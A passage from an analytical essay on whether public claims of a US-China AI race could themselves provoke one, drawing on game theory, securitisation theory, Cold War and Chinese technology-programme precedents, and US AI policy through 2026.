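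The argument about autocracy adds to the danger by giving both sides something to fear. Aschenbrenner and Amodei tell Americans that they could lose their freedom for good if China wins, and Amodei's suggestion that people may no longer be able to accept autocracy gives Chinese leaders reason to fear for their own rule. A race can start even if the fear takes hold in only one capital. If Washington alone adopts the higher threshold and begins to race, Beijing will notice and expect less American restraint. Beijing may then race too, even though its own view of the stakes has not changed.

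In general, the threshold is L / (L + G), where L is what a government loses by restraining when its rival races, and G is what it gains by restraining when its rival also restrains. In the first version of the game, L is 2 and G is 1.

| Version of the game | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | Lowest *p* at which restraint is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
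| Falling behind would cost the regime its power | 4 | 2 | 3 | −4 | 6/7 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous for both | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Racing alone brings dominance | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | None; racing is always best |

The third row shows how the same essays could make a race less likely. Many of them warn that people might lose control of AI that companies build in a hurry. If that danger lowers the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/2, and even a fairly suspicious government will hold back. The effect of a text such as "AI 2027" therefore depends on whether it makes readers more afraid of China or of the AI.

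A writer can also easily argue for racing by leaving out the possibility that neither side races. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built. He concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned that both countries could choose not to. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 leave out the same possibility.

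### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The last row of the table changes only the payoff from racing alone, from 3 to 5. If the rival holds back, racing now brings 5 and restraint 4. If the rival races, racing brings 2 and restraint 0. Racing is better in either case, so neither *p* nor public claims about it affect the choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by holding back. If Washington and Beijing were in this position all along, the race narrative was an accurate forecast and did not cause the race.

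But governments can only guess at their payoffs, and an essay can change those guesses. The 5 stands for the belief that the winner gains lasting dominance, which is part of the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. Such a policymaker might value a lone lead in AI at 3, much like a lead in aircraft. If Aschenbrenner's essay persuaded him that it was worth 5, he would see a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game, and he would choose to race even if he believed an American promise of restraint.

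Governments in a prisoner's dilemma can still cooperate if they expect to play it many times, because each can punish the other for cheating. Jervis therefore suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a state loses little if its rival cheats once. That doesn't help if, as Aschenbrenner believes, a single act of cheating could end the game. It might help if Arbel and Tokson are right that rivals soon catch up.

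### A provocateur with nothing but words

In the stag hunt, the person who voices suspicion is one of the hunters, whereas an essayist is a bystander. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) examines whether a bystander can start a conflict just by speaking, when everyone knows he wants one.

The two economists imagine leaders A and B, who must each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. Neither knows how much the other would mind being hawkish. Some leaders mind so little that they are always hawkish, and some mind so much that they never are. Moderates fall in between and are hawkish only if they think the other leader probably will be.

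A third person, whom the economists call a provocateur, lives in A's country and knows A's preferences. He wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. He can only send a public message, which has no direct downside for him and binds nobody.

Both leaders have reason to take even a known troublemaker seriously, because he chooses when to provoke. A provocation makes B more hawkish, which he doesn't want, so he sends one only when A is wavering and it would tip A from dove to hawk. When B hears it, B infers that A is about to turn hawkish, and nearly always does the same. A expects this and turns hawkish too. Both leaders have predicted each other correctly, but they are worse off than if the provocateur had never existed.

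*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a simpler version that a reader can work through with numbers. "Fear" is what a dovish leader loses if the other is hawkish, and "greed" is what a hawkish leader gains if the other is dovish. If fear is 6, greed is 2, and the cost of being hawkish is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, then without a provocateur each leader is hawkish a third of the time and both are dovish 44 per cent of the time. With a provocateur, both are dovish 36 per cent of the time. The provocateur sends a provocation only about 10 per cent of the time, but when he does, leader A is certain to be hawkish and leader B has a 60 per cent chance of being hawkish.

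His silence also does a little damage, because B can infer from it that A isn't wavering and so is more likely to be a hawk already. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue.

The earlier game fits the same scheme. Fear rises when restraining alone becomes worse, and greed rises when racing alone becomes better. A government that would get 5 from racing alone corresponds to a leader who is hawkish whatever happens, so no provocateur can influence it.

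The result also depends on fear outweighing greed, so that one leader's hawkishness encourages the other's. When greed is greater, as in the game of chicken, a moderate backs down if he expects a fight. The provocateur is then powerless, because alarming B would only make A more timid. Baliga and Sjöström connect the two cases to the First and Second World Wars, much as Jervis does. Amodei's entente strategy rests on the assumption that isolated adversaries will eventually back down, while critics of the race narrative assume that they will race harder.

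The model is uncomfortable for those critics because it implies that a bystander known to want peace has no influence when fear is greater than greed. Everyone knows he would call for calm whatever A was planning, so they learn nothing from hearing him do it. But Baliga and Sjöström show that if incurable hawks are rare enough, messages between the leaders themselves can make peace almost certain, even where both would have been hawkish without communicating.

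Making peace offers in public can be risky, though. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two groups whose older and younger members meet over many generations. When word gets out that a costly gesture of peace has worked, later generations trust each other and the peace lasts, but news of a failed gesture makes them more sceptical and can prolong conflicts.

### Does an essayist fit the model?

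Aschenbrenner has roughly the motives of a provocateur. He wanted the United States to build superintelligence and China to accept limits, and he said so openly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fit that description less well because they oppose an American Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner matches the provocateur less closely in what he knew. Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur knows exactly what A is thinking, and their examples are political insiders such as Ariel Sharon, whose visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in 2000 helped spark the Second Intifada. Aschenbrenner was an outsider predicting a government project that did not yet exist. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, would be a much better fit.

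A provocateur who doesn't know what the US leader is thinking may get the opposite of what he wants. He may alarm China's leader while the US leader stays dovish, so that China starts racing and the United States does not. This is more likely when tensions are low, because a leader who was not close to turning hawkish is harder to push into it.

The model also leaves out what the essays say. The provocateur's message affects B only through what B infers about A from the decision to send it. Aschenbrenner argues at length about what superintelligence could do, and a Chinese official might be convinced without concluding anything about Washington. That would change the official's payoffs, which the model treats as fixed. So even if essayists are poor provocateurs, their arguments could still encourage a race.

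The model helps to explain why governments might not ignore such talk. Neither leader gains by being the only one to ignore a provocation, since each expects the other to react. They could agree to stay calm, but even a leader who planned to be hawkish would want the other to agree, so the promise would be little evidence of either leader's intentions. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home, as might an American president who dismissed the idea of a race with China.

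A provocation is even more dangerous when a rival can't tell whether the government is behind it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, described how American naval patrols entered the Gulf of Tonkin in early 1965 with orders to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. Baliga and Sjöström think the North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether top American leaders had approved. Chinese readers face a milder form of this uncertainty when the head of a company with Pentagon contracts writes that America must win.

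### The language of survival

Games of this kind start with the payoffs already fixed. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, describes how people come to see something as a matter of survival. Someone with authority declares that the survival of something the audience values, usually their country, is under threat. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as detaining people without trial. The number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether people see a threat this way. A missile that killed five people might start a war, while diplomats would probably deal with power station smoke that drifted over a border and killed ten people a year.

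In 2023 the political scientist Nathan Sears used the theory to study threats to all of humanity. He examined ten cases, from the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s to climate change and AI. In each case, some people described a threat to humanity, which called for restraint by all countries, while others described a threat to the nation, which called for strength. Sears found that international action fell short when the great powers did not agree that the danger to humanity came first. The great powers are both the main speakers and the main audience in these debates, and each tends to fear losing to a rival more than it fears a shared danger. Failure is not inevitable, since Sears's cases include at least partial successes on the ozone layer, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

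Critics have used this work against Aschenbrenner. By one count, "Situational Awareness" mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times, and uses "existential" more often about the race with China than about the risk AI poses to humanity. He could reply that he wants an American lead partly to allow time to make AI safe. The critics doubt that a government would use the lead that way. Once officials believe the country's survival depends on staying ahead, they are unlikely to agree to the six-month pause his plan allows for.

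Much of this could be restated as a change in payoffs. An official who worries about humanity thinks a mutual race would be worse than it had seemed, and so is more willing to hold back. One who worries about the nation is less willing, because falling behind now seems worse. Payoffs may also explain Sears's results even if rhetoric had no effect. Governments may have found it easier to cooperate over the ozone layer because the chemicals that damaged it offered no military advantage. Existing distrust may explain both why they failed to share control of atomic energy and why they used the language of national survival.

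Securitisation theory makes some predictions that differ from the assurance game's, including one about how a government responds to news that its rival is holding back. In the game, such news makes the government more willing to hold back too. Securitisation theory suggests that once staying ahead has become a question of survival, a government may keep racing even if nobody is racing against it. These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice, because when the stakes are high enough, the game also predicts that a government will race unless it is nearly certain that its rival will hold back. If the payoff for restraining alone is −40, for example, the government must be about 98 per cent sure.

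The game and securitisation theory differ more clearly in the kind of measures they predict. The game has only two moves, restrain and race, whereas securitisation theory predicts secrecy, emergency powers and less room for debate. By that standard, the loosened chip controls and the lack of nuclear-style secrecy that Rendall and colleagues noted suggest that the US government either did not fully believe its own talk of a race or gave more weight to other interests.

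Attitudes can also change while the technology stays much the same. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons after 1945. American officials seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953, but not in the Gulf War of 1991, when small ones might have had some military use. Other scholars dispute how much the taboo explains. But if she is right, people can change what counts as acceptable in the name of security, and the payoffs in the game have to be explained by something outside the game.

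### Forty-three rehearsals of a race

The nearest thing to watching people make these choices is Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies, typically two of each. Each turn, teams choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides the outcome.

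*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games run between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies generally raced each other, and often neglected safety while assuring governments that it mattered. Teams tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one. When one side was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI. Teams usually cooperated only when governments made them, and even then they often deceived each other. The games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

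The facilitators became more worried about war over the years. They also came to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that both democratic and non-democratic governments will keep their autonomy. In the worked example, such an agreement might raise a government's payoff for restraining alone from −4 back to 0, because the government would know that it will survive even if it falls behind. The threshold for restraint would then drop from 6/7 to 2/3.

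But these games are weak evidence about real governments. The designers built the exercise around conditions that resemble a race and gave the teams goals to win. Three people helped design the exercise, ran the games, judged the results of players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

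The players were also unusual. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI races. None of the in-person games was in China. Players who already knew the race narrative may have acted it out. Almost all the games took place before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, so his readers can't have caused the pattern, but the idea of a race was familiar long before then. Measuring the effect of the claim itself would require running the same game with and without a public announcement that the other side was racing, which the facilitators did not do.

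## Earlier cases in which fear of a rival's programme drove one's own

Governments have several times started or enlarged a programme because they feared a rival's. Four cases bear on the race narrative. In two, Americans overestimated an enemy, and in the other two, China responded to news from the West. None began with an essay, but they show what leaders paid attention to and how long they took to act.

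### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. They noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. They asked only for an official contact for the physicists, help with money for experiments, and a supply of ore. Roosevelt did not approve a large effort until October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, so fear of Germany was not the only cause.

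Germany considered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in 1942 and decided against it. *Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) gives the main reasons. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year, was not in a race. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

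The false belief did not come true, because Germany never responded to the American project, but the Soviet Union did. American secrecy helped alert at least one Soviet physicist. Szilard had urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to his own discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western physicists had published nothing new on fission. He inferred that they were working in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

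Flyorov was right, but his letter probably had less influence than espionage. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Soviet spies had obtained the British findings by autumn 1941. Even then, Stalin authorised only a small project. He made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima, when he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee with sweeping powers. Flyorov's inference still matters for AI, because a company or government that suddenly stops publishing may alarm a rival's scientists as much as one that boasts of its progress.

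### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November the secret Gaither Report, written by a panel of outside experts, warned President Dwight Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

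Khrushchev had chosen not to build many ICBMs. Ellsberg, then working on nuclear strategy at RAND, recalled that in 1958 the CIA and the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961. In June 1961 American intelligence agencies still estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, with better satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Ellsberg put the true figure at four missiles, against about forty American ones. Belfield dates the discovery to the June estimate, but in the declassified documents the sharp fall comes in September.

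By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines. The missile-gap scare helped start this build-up but explains its final size less well. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. He later approved 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air Force wanted far more and he doubted that Congress would accept fewer.

Historians and strategists disagree about how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one that followed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,618 ICBM launchers in service or under construction. In 1967 McNamara thought this growth was partly a reaction to American missiles, and that the United States would have built fewer if it had had better information. The timing partly supports his view. In October 1961 his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced how far ahead the United States was. A year later Khrushchev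 sent missiles to Cuba, partly to offset the American lead. After he had to withdraw them, a Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. In 1963 the Soviet government approved the missile that became its most numerous ICBM.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1974 that American analysts had underestimated Soviet deployments for much of the 1960s, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen while the Soviet force grew. We would not expect this if the two sides were merely reacting to each other. A superpower might also want as many missiles as its rival whether or not the rival had recently built more. The American lead probably made the Soviet build-up faster and more urgent. But nobody can show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have settled for a small force, and Belfield's suggestion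 that the scare brought ICBM stockpiles forward by about five years is an informed guess.

Khrushchev announced the largest nuclear test in history on 17 October 1961, four days before Gilpatric's speech. Belfield therefore credits the speech with too much in presenting the test, which took place on 30 October, as an immediate Soviet response to it.

### Star Wars and the 863 Program

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles. Three years later China approved the 863 Program, a national effort in advanced technology. This is the closest precedent for what critics of the race narrative fear, because the American announcement helped bring about the Chinese programme.

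Kulacki and Lewis (2009), in *A Place for One's Mat*, reconstruct the decision from Chinese histories. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, cancelled plans for human spaceflight and concluded that China should stay out of the space race. Reagan's speech did not mention China, but it set off a debate among Chinese officials and experts that lasted almost three years. Some wanted an ambitious technology programme, while others wanted to keep to modest projects until the economy was stronger. Neither side won, so policy stayed as it was.

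China at first said little in public about SDI. Roberts (2003), in *China and Ballistic Missile Defense*, describes some analysts who considered SDI a fair answer to Soviet missiles and others who feared it would make China's deterrent useless. China then had no more than half a dozen missiles that could reach Moscow or the United States. In September 1985 Deng wrote to former president Richard Nixon that China opposed any arms race in space.

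On 3 March 1986, four senior scientists from China's nuclear weapons programme bypassed the bureaucracy with a proposal. One of them, Wang Daheng, gave it to a former office mate who had married into Deng Xiaoping's family. The covering letter referred to the Star Wars plan and the reactions it would provoke in every country. According to the Shanghai broadcaster Kankanews, Western Europe had by then launched a joint research programme called Eureka, the Soviet bloc had drawn up its own plan, and Japan had adopted a ten-year technology policy.

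The four scientists argued that nobody would sell China truly advanced technology. According to Liu (2019), in *The 863 Program*, they warned that a country which started late might never recover. They also rejected waiting 10 or 15 years until China was richer. Two days later Deng told Premier Zhao Ziyang to have experts discuss the proposal and reach a decision without delay.

Some Chinese scientists thought that SDI's real purpose was to advance American technology and the American economy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space* (2008) describes the programme as a response to the motives China saw behind SDI. On that reading, Chinese advocates of a technology drive were responding to what they took to be American industrial policy, and it hardly mattered whether the missile shield would work. No shield existed, and the scientists were not trying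 to match a particular American weapon.

More than 200 experts spent months planning the programme, and they disagreed at first about whether it should serve mainly military or civilian ends. Deng intervened in April, favouring technologies with both uses but putting civilian uses first. The final plan was broad, covering biology, space, information technology, defence, automation, energy and new materials. Du, who once led the programme's laser experts, recalls in *"Two Bombs, One Satellite" and Innovation in Engineering* (2019) that its guiding principles included "limited goals". China aimed to narrow its gap with richer countries and seek breakthroughs in a few areas.

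Accounts differ on how much money the scientists requested. Kulacki and Lewis write that Wang Ganchang, another of the four, suggested a budget of 10 million yuan, while Xinmin Weekly (2019), the magazine that published Liu's article, reports that he asked for 200 million a year. Both agree that the leadership approved 10 billion, a sum that stunned the scientists. The leadership expected the work to take about 15 years, so the money, spread evenly, comes to some 670 million yuan a year, or around 3 per cent of China's defence budget for 1986. Kulacki and Lewis compare the full 10 billion to half of that budget, which makes it sound like a crash programme because it sets the total for all 15 years against a single year's spending.

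China might well have started something similar without Reagan. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* attributes the proposal to a worldwide technological revolution and the competition it brought. According to RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009), the scientists complained that decades of military priorities had crippled civilian research. The Party had already ordered a reform of science in 1985. After China tried and failed to buy an American communications satellite in the late 1970s, its technical leaders decided they would have to develop advanced space technology themselves.

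Still, the four scientists mentioned Star Wars in a one-paragraph letter to the one man who could overrule the bureaucracy, so they must have expected it to persuade him. Zhan (2024), in *The U.S. "Star Wars" Program and the Transformation of China's National Defense Strategy*, also credits their proposal with moving China from criticising SDI to starting a programme of its own. SDI also influenced the scientists indirectly. France had promoted Eureka as an alternative to joining the American project, so some of the other foreign programmes that worried them were themselves responses to Reagan. Most likely, SDI affected when China acted and how ambitious it was, and gave an existing faction its best argument.

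An earlier American announcement had much less effect, although it explicitly targeted China. In 1967 McNamara proposed a missile defence designed to stop a Chinese attack but not a Soviet one. Chinese missile engineers reportedly began working harder on ways to get through it, but Roberts found no evidence of wide concern among China's leaders. Few records of the period are available, and the leaders may have been too occupied with the Cultural Revolution to pay much attention to American missile plans.

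### China's AI plan of 2017

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. Americans often quote its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 as evidence of a race. Accounts of the plan's origins usually mention two events from 2016.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game invented in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in May 2017, but that was probably too late to have prompted a plan published in July.

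In October 2016 the White House released a report on the future of AI and a strategy for federal AI research. Neither called for beating China, though the strategy noted that Chinese researchers had overtaken Americans in the number of papers mentioning deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress. Analysts of Chinese policy, including Elsa Kania, have argued that these reports influenced Beijing's AI plan. The plan said that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security. This shows that Chinese officials were watching other governments, but not that they would have done nothing otherwise.

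AI was already on the Chinese government's agenda. In March 2015 Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed project called China Brain, and that July the State Council included AI in its "Internet Plus" guidelines for the economy. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, four months before China did, though it had no ambition to dominate the world. Rapid progress in deep learning gave many governments a reason to act at about the same time.

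AlphaGo and the White House reports therefore probably made China's plan more ambitious and brought it forward, but they don't explain why China wanted one. The plan is also weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. Its targets include a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan by 2030, which is the kind of goal a government sets for an industry it wants to grow.

### When does an announcement move a rival?

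In the two Chinese cases, people inside the country already wanted a programme and could use the foreign news to argue for it. The news wasn't enough in 1983, when advocates and opponents were evenly matched, but it worked once the scientists could reach Deng. If American essays have a similar effect, the evidence should include Chinese scientists, companies or ministries citing them, or the policies they inspired, when asking for money. These advocates might exaggerate the American threat for the same reasons Altman had to warn of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

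Leaders also paid more attention to announcements that came from governments or followed a visible achievement. Reagan could ask Congress for money, and Khrushchev's boasts were believable because Sputnik was in orbit. Flyorov had only an inference, and Stalin waited for an explosion. An essayist has no budget or weapon, so an essay is more likely to influence the Chinese government by first changing American policy than by alarming Chinese readers directly. The release of a powerful model might alarm them more than either the essay or the policy change, as AlphaGo did.

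China's past delays in responding make recent events harder to judge. It took three years to answer Reagan's speech with the 863 Program and nine to approve a new plan for human spaceflight, but only 16 months to publish a national AI plan after Lee Sedol's defeat. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" appeared in June 2024, so if China's leaders respond as slowly as they did to Reagan's speech, a response could still be on its way in late 2026. It might also take a form that alarmed Americans would not expect, since Beijing twice chose a broad programme for catching up in technology, with a large civilian part. Fear of an American superintelligence project could lead China to spend more on chips and factory software without starting a superintelligence project of its own.

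Announcing restraint does not reliably prevent a race either. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and Belfield argues that this is partly why they built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Rivals could also disbelieve a public American promise not to race for superintelligence, especially since outsiders cannot watch a company delete a model the way inspectors can watch a laboratory close.

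All four cases come from a biased sample. People remember them because somebody did start or enlarge a programme, and Belfield chose the German bomb and the missile gap as cautionary tales. Americans have also underestimated a rival. Some expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. The Chinese sources have a further bias because they were written after the 863 Program had become a national success, when it was flattering to remember four far-sighted scientists and a decisive leader. Officials who dismissed news of an American project had no reason to write memoirs about it.

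A fairer test would start with American announcements and count how many China responded to. It would include McNamara's 1967 missile defence announcement, which drew little response. That case is on record mainly because Roberts traced Chinese views of missile defence across nearly five decades, instead of starting from a Chinese programme and looking for its cause.

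## What the race claim changed in Washington

If American essays alarm Beijing mainly by changing American policy, they should have led Washington to adopt policies after 2024 that it otherwise would not have, but clear examples are hard to find. The broad limits on chip sales to China date from October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". After 2024, officials who spoke of a race often did the opposite of what the essayists had advised.

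### Before the essays

In 2017, when China published its AI plan, American officials began to fear losing an AI race. Washington at first restricted individual Chinese companies. It later extended the restrictions to advanced chips, the equipment for making them and technical support, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Washington imposed the broader restrictions three weeks later.

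These dates rule out the 2024 essays as a cause, but not the ideas in them. According to Transformer, the controls came partly from a fear that whichever country reached AGI first would dominate permanently. It cites a WIRED investigation that traced the key work to a few people with ties to the White House science office and a Georgetown University research centre. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and then worked for Schmidt's commission. Matheny went on to lead RAND, and a forthcoming RAND paper gave Amodei the name for his entente strategy. So the essays may have publicised ideas that some officials already held.

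Officials who had never heard of AGI also had reasons to support the controls. The Commerce Department publicly justified them by citing China's weapons and its surveillance of its own citizens. It is hard to tell how much the AGI argument added. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that state officials and pundits did much to create that narrative by presenting AI as a security threat, which suggests that the government was not just responding to other people's arguments.

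AGI became a more common worry in Biden's White House after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2025, Axios reporters described what senior officials had been telling them in private. They wrote that "every move, every risk was calculated" to keep China from reaching AGI first, a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote.

That same month the administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy advanced chips freely, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on sales to China. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models. The rule looks a lot like the coalition of democracies that Amodei had proposed three months earlier. But it was so complicated that officials had probably started work on it before then, and several of them already shared his assumptions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most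 of it took effect.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further than the White House had. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill a rated order before any others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

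The commission's own findings did not justify such urgency. It judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, that America and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success" in AI overall. A leading country might still want a crash programme to keep its lead, but none of these findings showed that China had started one.

The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the full report on the day it came out. It had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the American programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, told Reuters that day that "China is racing towards AGI". Anna Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, quoted him without giving any evidence for or against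 the claim. Lovely found nothing in the report to support it, and Helberg did not respond to his request for comment. Helberg later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

Lovely also found elementary mistakes. The report referred to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI as "a closed model". It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different goals, and the people running a programme would need to know which one they were pursuing.

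The missing evidence matters more than the mistakes, because someone can confuse product names and still be right about China. Lovely did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. If its leaders had secretly decided to race in 2024, their published plans from 2017 would not reveal it. The commissioners also received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence he could not see.

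But one commissioner's account suggests that the proposal did not depend on secret evidence. Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had argued for the idea by telling his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time. He did not want to rely on the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than they had thought. Aschenbrenner had given Americans similar advice.

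This argument has some merit, because intelligence agencies do miss things and a warning might come too late. But a commission that reasons this way would recommend the same programme whether or not China was racing, so its recommendation is not evidence about whether China is. When Axios also asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. The published interview does not address whether an American programme might start a Chinese one.

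Aschenbrenner's essay could have influenced the proposal. The essay called for a government project to build superintelligence and came out four months before the commission finished its research. It reached people close to power, including Ivanka Trump, who shared it on social media. But Kuiken doesn't mention it in the interview, and Altman had used the phrase "AGI Manhattan Project" as early as 2017.

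### What came of the recommendation

Three months after the report appeared, the commissioners were still promoting it to lawmakers and officials, while Congress was mostly occupied with a budget bill. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) highlights ten recommendations. One, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, and none of the public ones repeats the call for an AGI programme.

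The commission did propose a national goal called "Quantum First". It wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break encryption, and that China is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken made the same argument about AGI, but this time the commission said it was making an assumption.

President Trump took up the comparison with the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he signed an order that created the Genesis Mission and described it as similar in urgency and ambition. But the mission's purpose was to use AI for scientific research under the Department of Energy, which a government could want without believing that superintelligence was near.

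By 2026 Congress was also hearing accounts of China in which AGI mattered much less. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) is about cheap, openly available Chinese models and the data China's factories produce by using them. It warns that even effective limits on computing power for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. In April, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He compared the $53 billion Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

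### What companies wanted from the argument

Companies have used the race with China to argue for many policies. The most detailed account is "When the chips are down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which Lu summarised for Transformer.

Defence contractors used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. We can't conclude that the argument led to the contracts, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI and Schmidt's commission had asked for a much larger increase.

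Other companies used the race claim to resist regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one common assumption in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. This is the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests by building their products. One speaker warned senators against adopting China's approach to regulation. The hearings began a year before Aschenbrenner's essay appeared.

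OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration in March 2025 mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the submission's warning about a CCP "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race.

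Abiri, a law professor, does not dispute that the United States should want to be secure against China. He questions whether deregulation would help, since it would have to produce a lasting lead. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. He also argues that well-designed rules often help companies innovate. If rivals catch up within months, permanently weaker safety rules are hard to justify for a temporary lead, though a company could reply that a shrinking gap is a reason to hurry.

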